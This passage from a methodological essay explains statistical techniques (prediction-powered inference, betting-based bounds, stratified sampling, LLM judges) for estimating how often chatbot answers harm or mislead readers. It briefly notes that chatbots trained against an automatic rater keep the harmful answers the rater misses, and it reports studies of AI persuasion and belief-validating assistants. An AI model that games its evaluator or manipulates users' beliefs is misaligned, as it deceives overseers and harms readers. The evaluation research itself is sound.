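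Intervals based on betting are much narrower. To test whether the harm rate could be as high as m, the researcher starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each participant staying unharmed, at odds that would be fair if the rate were m. In the notation of *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026), the capital after t participants is

K = ∏ [1 + λᵢ(Xᵢ − 1)], with Xᵢ = (1 − Yᵢ)/(1 − m).

Here λᵢ is the share of the capital at stake, between 0 and 1, not the weight from PPI++. An unharmed participant multiplies the capital by 1 + λᵢm/(1 − m) and a harmed one by 1 − λᵢ. If the rate is m or higher, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The researcher can therefore rule out every m for which the capital reaches 20.

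Staking everything each time gives a capital of 1/(1 − m)ⁿ after n unharmed participants. The capital reaches 20 when (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives the rule of three again. But the first harmed participant reduces the capital to zero, so researchers usually stake less. The table shows one-sided 95% upper bounds for 30,000 people, in cases per 10,000 readers.

| Method | Nobody harmed | One person harmed |
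|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0 (invalid) | 0.9 (invalid) |
| Exact binomial | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Betting the whole capital | 1.0 | Stays at the bound reached before the harm |
| Betting half the capital | 2.0 | Up to 2.5 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 71 | 71 |

Angelopoulos and colleagues cap the stake at half and bet in both directions to get a two-sided interval. If nobody is harmed, the upper bound they get on the rate of harm from n human responses is about 7.4/n.

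Adding predictions does not lower these bounds if the model flags nobody. Suppose the researcher allows a 4.5% chance of error for the rectifier and 0.5% for the average prediction. Even with the best possible bets, 30,000 people and a million profiles give a bound of 1.09 in 10,000, slightly higher than the bound from the people alone.

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, avoid dividing the error by building the predictions into the bets. An e-value is a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, and the capital above is an example. Let e(Y) be the factor by which a person's outcome would multiply the capital, and e(f) the factor for the predicted outcome. The researcher collects each person's outcome with probability π, and ξ is 1 if this happens and 0 if not. The new factor is

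e(f) + [e(Y) − e(f)] × ξ/π.

Since ξ/π averages 1, this factor has the same expected value as e(Y), however bad the predictions are. But the factor must never be negative, and it is roughly 1 − λ/π when someone predicted to be safe comes to harm, so the stake λ cannot exceed π. A researcher who collects outcomes for 1% of people can therefore bet on a hundred times as many people as have outcomes, but with only a hundredth of the stake on each. If nobody is predicted to come to harm and no harm is observed, the bound is again 3/n, where n counts only the people with real outcomes.

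*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) uses a cruder method, with a larger penalty when labels are rare. It combines cheap scores with occasional human audits and allows the corrected errors a range of 2/π, where π is the audit rate. If people audit 1% of cases, the range is 200.

In return, these methods let researchers check the results after every participant and stop at any time, a practice that would invalidate an ordinary interval. Researchers can also improve the model during the study. Csillag and colleagues estimated how common diabetes was from health surveys, using the true diagnosis for only 1% of people. Their interval was narrower than the one from those diagnoses alone or the one from the original PPI. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports a similar gain for the prevalence of phishing attacks. Diabetes is common,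 though, and survey answers about blood pressure and cholesterol help to predict it.

If a random sample of n people shows no harm, no method can reliably put the upper bound on the harm rate below about 3/n without an assumption about the simulator. A valid interval has to allow for the possibility that harm is just as common among people with low predicted risk as among those with high predicted risk, in which case the predictions would be irrelevant.

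### A simulator that finds most harmed readers

Now suppose the harm affects 1 reader in 1,000 and the simulator predicts it very well, flagging 1% of readers and catching 80% of those who would be harmed. Among 100,000 readers, the numbers would be as follows.

| | Harmed | Unharmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,980 | 99,000 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

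A flagged reader's risk is 8%, about 400 times that of an unflagged reader. Yet the correlation between flags and harm is low:

Cov(Y, f) = 0.0008 − 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00079,

ρ = 0.00079 / √(0.000999 × 0.0099) = 0.25.

Since ρ² is 0.063, even unlimited profiles would reduce the number of human participants needed by only about 6%. The correlation is low because 92% of flagged readers come to no harm. In a random sample of 30,000 people, about 300 would be flagged, and 24 of those would come to harm.

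The saving also requires a large sample, because λ depends on the few people who are both flagged and harmed. For normally distributed data with this correlation, cross-fitted PPI++ needs at least 36 responses to be more precise than the human mean. For the rare harm, it needs at least about 2,700 responses, according to Mani and colleagues' general variance formula.

### Choosing whom to study

The same flags are much more valuable for deciding whom to recruit. Let W₁ and W₂ be the population shares of flagged and unflagged readers, p₁ and p₂ their risks, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers recruited from each group. The estimated harm rate is W₁p̂₁ + W₂p̂₂, with variance

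W₁²S₁²/n₁ + W₂²S₂²/n₂, where S² = p(1 − p) in each group.

For a fixed total n, the variance is smallest when each group's sample is proportional to W × S. This is the formula behind Neyman's rule for dividing interviews between groups. In the example,

W₁S₁ = 0.01 × √(0.08 × 0.92) = 0.00271,

W₂S₂ = 0.99 × √(0.000202 × 0.999798) = 0.01407.

The flagged group, 1% of readers, should therefore make up 0.00271/0.01678 = 16% of the sample. The variance becomes

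(W₁S₁ + W₂S₂)²/n = 0.000282/n,

compared with 0.000999/n for a random sample. This is a 3.5-fold reduction, so about 8,460 people would give the same precision as 30,000 chosen at random. Their responses would cost about $42,000 instead of $150,000.

The calculation assumes a large pool of real people with profiles. Invented profiles won't work because the developer has to recruit the people the model flags. The study needs about 1,370 flagged participants, so the developer must screen at least 137,000 people, or ten times as many if only a tenth of those invited take part. Screening 137,000 people costs $1,370 at a cent per prediction.

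Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, generalise this idea from two groups to a separate selection probability π(X) for each person. With M people in the pool, their estimator is

θ̂ = (1/M) Σ [ f(Xᵢ) + (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)) ξᵢ/π(Xᵢ) ],

and its variance is

(1/M) { Var(Y) + E[ (Y − f(X))² (1/π(X) − 1) ] }.

Dividing by π(X) gives less weight to the types of people whom the researcher recruits more often. If everyone is equally likely to be selected, the estimator is ordinary PPI. The best π(X) is proportional to the typical size of the prediction error, √E[(Y − f)² | X]. If the model predicts the correct risks in the example, a flagged reader is 19 times as likely to be selected as an unflagged one, as under Neyman's rule. Zrnic and Candès describe the method as stratifying a population by the model's certainty. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model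 Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) derives a version with fixed groups, each with its own λ.

The square root in the rule matters a lot for rare harms. For yes-or-no outcomes, Zrnic and Candès suggest twice the probability of the less likely answer as a simple measure of uncertainty. For a rare harm, this measure is proportional to the risk itself, not to its square root. Using it to select people would take 80% of the sample from the flagged group, and the estimate would be no more precise than one from a random sample.

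### Harmed readers whom the simulator misses

With the best allocation, unflagged readers account for 20% of the harm but 84% of the variance. A sample of 8,460 readers would include about 7,090 unflagged readers, with only one or two expected cases of harm among them. With so few cases, the normal approximation is unreliable for this group, and the developer would again need an exact interval.

The developer also doesn't know in advance what share of harmed readers the simulator catches. The table shows how many fewer participants each approach needs than a random sample without predictions if the simulator still flags 1% of readers but catches fewer of the harmed ones. In the last column, 8.6% of the sample comes from the flagged group, which is halfway between the planned share and the share in a random sample.

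| Harmed readers caught | Random sample with PPI++ | 16% of sample flagged | 8.6% of sample flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 72% | 70% |
| 50% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 4% | 11% |
| 1% (random flags) | 0% | −17% | −7% |

A compromise between selecting people by the simulator's uncertainty and selecting them at random gives up very little precision if the simulator is as good as hoped, and limits the loss if it is not. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, developed a method for choosing such a compromise from estimates of the model's errors, with a safety margin in case those estimates are wrong. They tested it on a post-election survey by Pew, using a model trained on little data. Selecting people by the model's uncertainty was less precise than selecting them at random, and the compromise was more precise than both. In large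 samples, the best compromise is never worse than random selection, but estimating it requires some knowledge of where the model goes wrong, which for rare harms means having already seen some of the harmed people the model misses.

If the study finds no harm, recruiting more flagged readers makes the bound slightly worse. The harm could all be in the unflagged group, which now makes up 84% of the sample instead of 99%, so the bound rises from 3/n to about 3.5/n.

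The developer could get a much lower bound by assuming that the simulator catches at least 80% of harmed readers. If none of n₁ flagged readers comes to harm, their risk is at most 3/n₁ and the overall rate is at most

0.01 × (3/n₁) / 0.8.

This reaches 1 in 10,000 with only 375 people, all flagged. The assumption replaces more than 29,000 participants, but those 375 people provide no evidence for it. Testing it would require looking for harmed readers among those without flags, which is the expensive task the developer was trying to avoid.

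### Exposing vulnerable people

Choosing participants by predicted risk also means choosing people because the text is more likely to hurt them. A random sample of 30,000 would include about 30 harmed readers, while the equally precise sample of 8,460 chosen by risk would include about 111. The better the simulator is at finding vulnerable people, the harder it is to justify showing them the text, and an ethics committee would have good reason to refuse. Stopping at the first serious harm would limit the damage, and a betting interval would remain valid, but someone would already have been harmed.

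The developer could instead measure a milder outcome, called a proxy. Healthy participants could read the answer, imagine having a high fever, and say whether they would see a doctor or wait. The researchers would correct any misunderstanding before anyone acted on it. If 2% say they would wait, about 3,000 people are enough to estimate this share to within half a percentage point. PPI++ also works better when the outcome is less rare.

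To turn the 2% into a harm rate, the developer needs two further numbers:

P(harm) = P(would wait) × P(harm | would wait) + P(would not wait) × P(harm | would not wait).

If nobody in the second group could come to harm, the rate would be at most 2%. Showing that it is no higher than 1 in 10,000 would also require evidence that no more than 1 in 200 of those who say they would wait come to harm. But people in the second group could come to harm too, because people don't always do what they say. If 1 in 5,000 of them did, the overall rate would be at least about 2 in 10,000. PPI can correct the simulated answers to the survey question, but it can't supply the probability of harm in either group. General ratings of well-being are an even weaker substitute. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that quality-of-life scales cannot replace a detailed evaluation of safety.

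If the answer is already in use, the developer can study people who have already read it. This avoids exposing anyone just for research, but finding no harm is informative only if the developer would have noticed it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many people they studied and for how long. Complaints are a poor basis for estimating the rate of harm, since many harmed readers may never complain. Suppose 600,000 people read the answer and none reports harm. If 1 in 20 harmed readers would report it, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 1 in 10,000, but if only 1 in 200 would, it is 1 in 1,000. Drug regulators' guidance likewise advises against using spontaneous reports to calculate how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

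To attribute harm to the chatbot's answer, researchers need a comparison group, like the one in the methoxyflurane study. People who ask a chatbot about a cold may be sicker than those who don't, or less able to see a doctor. The comparison is fair only if the researchers measure and adjust for every such difference that affects the outcome.

Following up a random sample of readers is more reliable than waiting for complaints. Csillag and colleagues tested this kind of monitoring on a model that identified forest types, checking about 0.5% of its predictions. When they gradually corrupted the data, their method detected the rise in errors much sooner than using the checked cases alone. Using uncorrected predictions triggered an alarm too early, before the error rate had crossed the limit. The developer could monitor a random share of readers in the same way, if they agree and the follow-up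 reliably finds out what happened to them. Showing that the rate of harm is below 1 in 10,000 would still take about 30,000 follow-ups without any cases of harm, but all of those people would have read the answer anyway.

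## Does it work better when people only rate the text?

A developer can claim that a chatbot's health answers seldom harm their readers, or that people who rate the answers seldom judge them harmful, false or unhelpful. Predicting readers' reactions is relevant to the first claim. For the second, the language model serves as an automatic rater, often called a judge. It receives a question, the chatbot's answer and a set of rating rules, and predicts the rating a person would give. People and the model both rate the answers in the labelled sample, while only the model rates those in the unlabelled sample. The estimator is the same as before.

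Combining human and LLM ratings of a text is the established use of PPI in AI evaluation, and it usually saves more human work than simulating readers does. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives sample-size formulas that depend on how well the two kinds of rating predict each other.

### Why ratings are easier to predict

In the study of the answer about colds, everyone read the same text, so it misled only some of them because of differences between the readers. A profile contains little information about those differences. In a study of ratings, the texts differ, often in obvious ways. For example, people will rate an answer that recommends leftover antibiotics worse than one that recommends rest, and the automatic rater has the same text and rules as they do.

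Averaging several people's ratings of each text also makes the target more predictable. Suppose half the variance in single ratings comes from differences between texts and half from differences between raters. A perfect prediction of the average opinion of each text would correlate at √0.5 = 0.71 with one person's ratings and at √(0.5/0.6) = 0.91 with the average of five people's, though this takes five times as many ratings.

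In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), an author reviewed 624 responses to harmful requests without seeing the automatic ratings. The automatic rater missed 3 of the 366 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 6 of the 258 safe ones. That implies a correlation of 0.97 between the automatic ratings and the author's, whereas the best simulated reactions in the Swedish vaccination trial reached about 0.39.

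The 0.97 depends on more than half the responses being harmful. The table applies the same error rates to samples with fewer harmful responses.

| Share of responses that are harmful | Correlation | Largest effective sample size from 100 human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 59% (as in the test) | 0.97 | 1,707 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 497 |
| 2% | 0.67 | 182 |
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 104 |

When harm is rare, even a 2.3% false-alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds the largest advantage over human ratings alone when the true rate is near 50%. Many validation studies deliberately include a lot of harmful text. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports about 94% agreement with people on 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses per language, and *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026)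 reports high agreement (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) on 185 responses that oversampled unsafe ones. A developer can't tell from either figure how many ratings the method would save on ordinary traffic.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if the automatic rater is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The row for 2% shows why. The chatbot fails on 2% of responses and the automatic rater errs on 2.3%. Even if the rater caught every harmful response, at least half of its flags would be false alarms, which keeps the squared correlation below about 0.5. The savings in their experiments were smaller still.

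### How often do people rate the answers harmful?

Suppose the developer draws 20,500 health questions at random from last month's traffic, and an automatic rater checks the chatbot's answer to each. Trained raters label a random 500 of the answers and judge 20 of them (4%) harmful. The automatic rater flags 18 of those 20 and 12 of the other 480, or 6.0% of the labelled answers. It flags 6.8% of the 20,000 unlabelled answers.

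The covariance between human and automatic ratings is 18/500 − 0.04 × 0.06 = 0.0336, which gives a correlation of 0.72 and

λ = 0.0336 / (1.025 × 0.0564) = 0.58,

θ̂ = 0.04 − 0.58 × (0.060 − 0.068) = 0.045.

With the automatic rater's predictions, the 95% PPI++ interval runs from 3.3% to 5.7%. The human ratings alone would give 2.3% to 5.7%. Getting an interval as narrow as the PPI++ one without predictions would take about 1,017 human ratings, about twice as many as were used.

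The 4.5% applies only to last month's health questions, this version of the chatbot, and these raters' judgments under these rules. If the developer had drawn the questions from a set of attacks meant to provoke harmful answers, the result would apply to that set and not to the answers ordinary users receive.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed a test for certifying that such a rate is below a limit. It works from the automatic rater's error rates, which here are a 90% chance of flagging a harmful answer and a 2.5% chance of flagging a harmless one. If 7% of answers were harmful, the automatic rater would flag

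0.07 × 0.90 + 0.93 × 0.025 = 8.6%.

The automatic rater flagged only 6.8%, which is low enough to certify a harm rate under 7%. The cutoff is 7.2% after allowing for sampling error in all three rates. The test can't certify a rate under 6% from the same data, but PPI++ can, because its one-sided upper bound is 5.5%. This fits what Feng and colleagues found on SafeRLHF, a data set of chatbot responses with safety labels, where PPI was usually the more powerful method. Their test does show what kind of errors the automatic rater makes, which helps in choosing a rater. But it relies on a normal approximation, which they warn may be inaccurate for rare failures.

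### Getting more from the same human ratings

An automatic rater may be reliable on clear cases but erratic on borderline ones. Fisch and colleagues therefore sorted texts into ten groups by automatic score, gave each group its own λ, and collected more human ratings where the automatic ones seemed less certain. On machine-written summaries, PPI++ made the confidence interval up to about 10% narrower than human ratings alone did, and the stratified method made it up to about 20% narrower. On answers to factual questions, the reductions were up to about 20% with PPI++ and 30% with the stratified method. They also equate 300 human ratings of summaries under their method with 600 human ratings used alone. That looks too high, since an interval 20% narrower corresponds to about 470 ratings.

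Developers can often choose between several automatic raters at different prices. Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, work out how to spend a budget on them:

1. Every automatic rater scores the texts that people have rated. This shows how closely each one tracks the human ratings, and how far the automatic raters duplicate one another.
2. An optimisation program decides how many further texts each rater, or combination of raters, should score, and what weight each set of scores gets. It minimises the variance within the budget, under the condition that the automatic raters' biases cancel.
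3. The researcher collects those scores and computes the weighted estimate.

One possible result is a cascade, in which people correct an expensive rater and the expensive rater corrects a cheap one:

θ̂ = Ȳ − λ(s̄_L − s̄_N) − κ(c̄_N − c̄_M).

Here s̄_L is the expensive rater's mean score on the human-rated texts, and s̄_N is its mean score on a larger sample. The cheap rater's mean score is c̄_N on that larger sample and c̄_M on a third, even larger one. λ and κ are weights. Each bracket has an expected value of zero, however biased the raters are.

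Cowen-Breen and colleagues tested the method on people's preferences between two chatbots, errors in mathematical proofs, and the factual accuracy of biographies. With 250 labelled examples, it had a lower error at every budget than PPI++ with any single automatic rater or with all of them together. None of the three data sets concerns harm, and the labels treated as true for the biographies were majority votes of five answers from a stronger model. On the proofs, letting the automatic rater reason for longer made its scores track the truth better but didn't remove their bias, which PPI corrects anyway.

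Sharing information helps when a study needs many estimates with few ratings for each. Emmenegger and colleagues examined whether three chatbots gave different answers about the 2024 US presidential election to users who stated their race or party. This required 72 comparisons, each covering 186 questions. In a survey of 5,760 people, they collected five ratings of how similar two answers were in meaning, for 40 pairs of answers per comparison. For each comparison, the curve-fitting method mentioned earlier takes three steps:

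1. Set aside its human ratings, and use the 2,840 rated pairs from the other 71 comparisons to learn a curve that converts automatic scores into human ones.
2. Apply the curve to the automatic scores for all 186 questions.
3. Measure the remaining error on the comparison's own 40 rated pairs, and subtract it.

A badly fitting curve therefore makes the estimate less precise but adds no bias. A second version combines this curve with one learned from the comparison's own ratings, which helps when the relationship between people's ratings and the automatic ones varies between comparisons.

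Both versions gave narrower intervals than ordinary PPI on the human ratings. Nobody knows the true values for those ratings, so Emmenegger and colleagues checked coverage in a separate test with one language model in place of the people. Tuning λ on so few ratings made the intervals too narrow, so they set λ to 1 for the human data.

### Blind spots that raters share

If a chatbot wrongly believes that some drug combination is safe, an automatic rater built on a similar model may believe it too. Suppose the automatic rater in the worked example therefore catches only 10 of the 20 harmful answers. The people still find all 20, and the developer chose the 500 answers at random, so the estimate stays unbiased. But the correlation falls to 0.45, and the effective sample size falls from 1,017 to 626.

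This protection disappears if people check only the flagged answers. They would then confirm 10 harmful answers in 500, and the developer would report a harmful-answer rate of 2% instead of 4%. The protection also weakens if the raters can see the automatic verdict and defer to it.

Switching to a stronger automatic rater may not remove the blind spot. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) examined 10 harmful responses that a safety rater had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one, the same one. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of 9 where the original rater had been unsure. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models repeated at least 82 of 84 confident errors by one automatic rater. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that polling an automatic rater repeatedly adds little when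 its errors are correlated.

Training can make the overlap worse. If the developer trains the chatbot to score well with the automatic rater, the harmful answers that remain tend to be the ones the rater misses.

### Whose rating counts?

People disagree about harm even when they follow the same rules. The two annotators in *Jev-as-a-Reward* gave conflicting labels to 29 of 200 responses, and one designated annotator's label was used for those responses. Designating the other annotator could have changed the share of harmful responses in that sample by up to 14.5 percentage points. Adding more automatic ratings would not reduce this uncertainty, because PPI corrects them towards whichever human labels the researcher chooses.

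The estimand also depends on how the ratings are combined. If 40% of raters would call each answer harmful, the average rating is 40%, but by majority vote no answer is harmful. A majority vote can hide a danger that only some raters, such as people with the illness in question, recognise. Feng and colleagues warn that any bias in the human labels carries over into the certificate, and that "statistical validity should not be conflated with objective moral correctness".

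The number of raters matters as well as the number of ratings. If the same five people rate all 500 answers, a claim about what people in general would consider harmful is based on five clusters of ratings, one per person.

### From rated harm to harmed readers

An estimated 12.5% of people who read the rewritten answer about colds believed afterwards that antibiotics would help, but raters might well approve it because it contains no false statement and recommends nothing dangerous. Raters check what a text says, but its effect also depends on what readers already believe, what they skip and what they do next. A text that gives dangerous advice can also rate badly but do no harm, because the reader ignores the advice.

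Calculating a harm rate requires the risk for readers of answers rated harmful and for readers of all other answers, as with the survey question about waiting to see a doctor. The study of ratings estimates only the share of answers rated harmful, at 4.5%. Suppose the answers rated harmful hurt 20% of their readers and the others hurt 1%. The ratings then track harm well, since a bad rating means 20 times the risk. But the answers rated harmful add 0.045 × 0.20 = 0.90% to the overall harm rate and the others add 0.955 × 0.01 = 0.96%, so more than half of the harm comes from answers that weren't rated harmful. Removing every answer rated harmful would still leave about 1% of readers harmed.

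To bound the harm to readers, the developer therefore needs evidence about the answers that passed, and only people who read those answers can provide it. The evaluations by Fisch, Cowen-Breen, Emmenegger, Feng and their colleagues did not measure effects on readers. For example, the election study measured how much the chatbots' answers differed, but not whether any voter changed their mind. Emmenegger and colleagues also leave open how large a difference should cause concern.

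A direct test would randomly assign readers to answers with good ratings, answers with bad ratings or no answer, and compare their outcomes. It would need many answers of each kind, because the results for one answer may not hold for another. The ratings could then serve as the predictions in PPI, with readers' outcomes as the labels. In the example with risks of 20% and 1%, ratings and outcomes have a correlation of 0.29, so using the ratings would help at most as much as recruiting 9% more readers.

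## Is a guarantee about averages enough to call text safe?

Guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, sets a much higher standard than a bound on an average. Its aim is for AI systems to come with quantitative safety guarantees that others can check. Each guarantee has three parts:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world.
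2. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, provided that the world model is right.

For a chatbot, the outside world includes its readers. A specification for its answers about colds might allow at most 5% of readers to end up with the false belief about antibiotics. The world model would then have to give r(x), the share of readers misled, for every answer x the chatbot could write. Nobody has an equation for r(x), but a simulator could supply a prediction, m(x). Some researchers make large claims for simulators. Binz and colleagues fine-tuned a language model called Centaur on data from psychology experiments, and Hullman and colleagues quote them as saying that it can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language".

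If m(x) is the world model, a program that blocks every answer with m(x) above 5% meets the specification by construction. However, this proof applies only to simulated readers.

PPI can extend the result to real readers, on average. For the answers that the chatbot actually sends,

E[r(x)] = E[m(x)] + E[r(x) − m(x)].

The verifier proves that the first term is at most 5%. The second term is the simulator's average error, which the developer can estimate by showing some of those answers to people. If the upper 95% confidence limit for the error is 3 points, the chatbot misleads at most 8% of readers on average. The 8% bound is not proven, because about 1 study in 20 would give an error limit that is too low. A single answer could also mislead far more than 8% of its readers.

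The developer has to measure the error on answers that passed the filter. Say the true rates of candidate answers vary around 12% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the simulator's errors average zero with the same standard deviation. If both follow a normal distribution, the answers with a predicted rate of 5% have an average true rate of

12 + [4² / (4² + 4²)] × (5 − 12) = 8.5%.

The filter favours answers whose risk the simulator underestimates. A developer who measured the average error on all the candidates would find zero and wrongly conclude that no correction was needed.

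### Which safety claims PPI can support

The table sorts some claims that a developer might want to make, from the easiest to support to the hardest.

| Claim about AI-written text | What PPI can contribute | What the developer must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| It shifts the average belief by less than a set amount | An interval for the average shift | The measured belief reflects the harm that matters |
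| On average, it is no worse than a human-written text | An interval for the difference | The human-written text is an acceptable standard |
| It seriously harms fewer than 1 reader in 100,000 | Very little beyond what the human participants show | The simulator finds a known share of harmed readers, unless about 300,000 people take part and none is harmed |
| It seriously harms no reader | Only a bound on the rate | People unlike the participants don't react very differently |
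| Every text the model could write is safe | An interval for the average over a defined population of texts | The world model is right for every text, reader and conversation |

The assumption behind the first claim can easily fail. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with a persuasive AI made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with the effects on behaviour, so we can infer little about one from a tight bound on the other. For the answer about colds, the developer would need to measure both what readers believe and whether they ask a doctor for antibiotics.

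For the second claim, the developer could show half the participants a leaflet written by doctors and decide how much worse the chatbot's answer may be, such as 3 percentage points. If both texts mislead 12% of readers, the study needs about 1,840 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of 3 points. With a PPI correlation of 0.35 and plenty of profiles, about 1,610 per group are enough. Each new version of the answer should be compared with the same leaflet. If it only has to come within 3 points of the previous version, five updates could raise the share of readers misled by 15 points without failing a test.

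A developer can make the last claim more manageable by limiting what the chatbot may write, for example to a fixed list of answers on dangerous topics. A verifier can prove that the program sends nothing else, and a study can estimate the average effect of each answer. But the chatbot then couldn't adapt its answers to the user, which is much of the reason for having one. An answer might also have a different effect at the end of a long conversation than in a survey.

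### Texts are a sample too

A study of one answer about colds supports a claim about that answer. A claim about all the chatbot's health answers needs a random sample of answers as well as of readers. Let τ² be the variance of the true rates between answers and σ² the variance of responses to the same answer. With T answers and n different readers for each,

Var(θ̂) = τ²/T + σ²/(nT).

Adding readers reduces only the second term. The table shows the standard error for 4,000 readers if answers mislead 12% of readers on average, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between answers.

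| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 4 answers, 1,000 readers each | 4.0 points |
| 40 answers, 100 readers each | 1.4 points |
| 4,000 answers, 1 reader each | 0.5 points |

A researcher who treated all the responses as independent would report a standard error of 0.5 points in every case. Simulation could in principle help with the first two designs. A simulator that predicted every answer's true rate perfectly and scored unlimited further answers would remove the first term and bring the standard error down to 0.5 points. But the developer can get practically the same precision without a simulator by giving each reader a different answer.

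Spreading readers this thinly gives a good estimate of the average but almost no information about individual answers. To certify that one answer harms fewer than 1% of its readers, the developer must test it on 299 readers and find no harm. An answer exactly at the 1% limit has a 5% chance of passing this test, so if 1,000 answers were all at the limit, about 50 would pass. The developer can keep the chance of even one wrong pass below 5% by making each test stricter, as with the intervals for 20 groups of readers. This approach, called the Bonferroni correction, raises the requirement to 986 readers per answer, or nearly a million in total.

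The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values of the 1,000 tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/1,000, and passes the first k answers. If the tests are independent, on average at most 5% of the answers that pass should have failed. That may be acceptable for a mild misunderstanding about colds, but it's hard to defend for advice that could kill someone.

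Neither correction helps if the chatbot changes after the study. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale, and the March 2025 version shifted them by 11.8. A developer with a limit of 10 points would have approved the August version, but the March version, also called GPT-4o, exceeded that limit.

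Instructions also affected persuasion. Across the experiments, models shifted opinions by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible and by 10.6 when told to focus on facts and evidence. In another test, the researchers generated at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive, which added 2.3 points for open-source models.

A hostile user can select texts in much the same way. If 1 answer in 1,000 is dangerous, an ordinary user will rarely see one, but someone who asks for 1,000 independent versions has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Attackers also adapt their prompts to what works, so a random sample of ordinary traffic doesn't represent the answers they get.

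Whole conversations can do harm that a test of single answers would miss. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with AI assistants, reports that assistants most often risked distorting users' beliefs by validating what the users already thought. In most of the groups of conversations it examined, the problem got worse as the conversation went on. A rater might accept every reply in such a conversation, so the developer needs to sample whole conversations. But simulating a reader's part in a long conversation is much harder than simulating one survey answer.

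### The case for averages

Regulators approve medicines largely on their average effects in randomised trials, then monitor them for rare side effects. If 3,000 patients take a new drug and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three. Regulators accept this uncertainty because they could never approve a drug if they required proof that it would harm nobody. Requiring the same proof for text would rule out the doctors' leaflet about colds, since someone will eventually misread it. No human-written text could meet that standard, so it is not much use for judging a chatbot.

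An average is also the right measure for some harms. An election depends on the net number of votes that change, so what matters is a persuasive chatbot's average effect on votes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured a chatbot's average effect on political attitudes in everyday use. They built the chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. For one group, it spent eight weeks arguing against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.069. The chatbot would have passed if the developer's limit had been 0.1 standard deviations.

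Some of the people who had used an unmodified chatbot then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, as in an ordinary survey experiment. This conversation shifted their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the estimated effect was 1 percentage point for the eight weeks (not distinguishable from zero) and 21 points for the one conversation.

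Part of the gap arose because the subject seldom came up. It appeared in about 3.4% of the first group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers paid people to use the chatbot and added features that encouraged talk about the economy. But rarity can't be the whole explanation. Being in the first group raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If each of those people had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would have been

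0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18,

about five times what the researchers found. A passing mention was evidently much less persuasive than a whole conversation on the subject.

The result matters for PPI because most studies that combine human and simulated participants give everyone the text, so they estimate its effect on people who read it. The effect of releasing a chatbot also depends on how many people get such a text. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies, but they warn that even a very small effect could matter in a close election.

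A one-off survey can also err in the other direction, by missing harm that builds up slowly. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Most of them used AI mainly for practical tasks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the 14-day group relative to the one-day group. The 14-day group also met more people in person and felt more socially supported, and these two results remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Their emotional state and broader wellbeing did not change significantly.

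An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is barely noticeable for one person, but it can be important for a population. If loneliness follows a normal distribution and 10% of people are above the threshold for severe loneliness, making everyone lonelier by that amount would raise the share to 11.9%, which is 19,000 more people in every million. Limiting the average effect is a sensible protection against this sort of harm.

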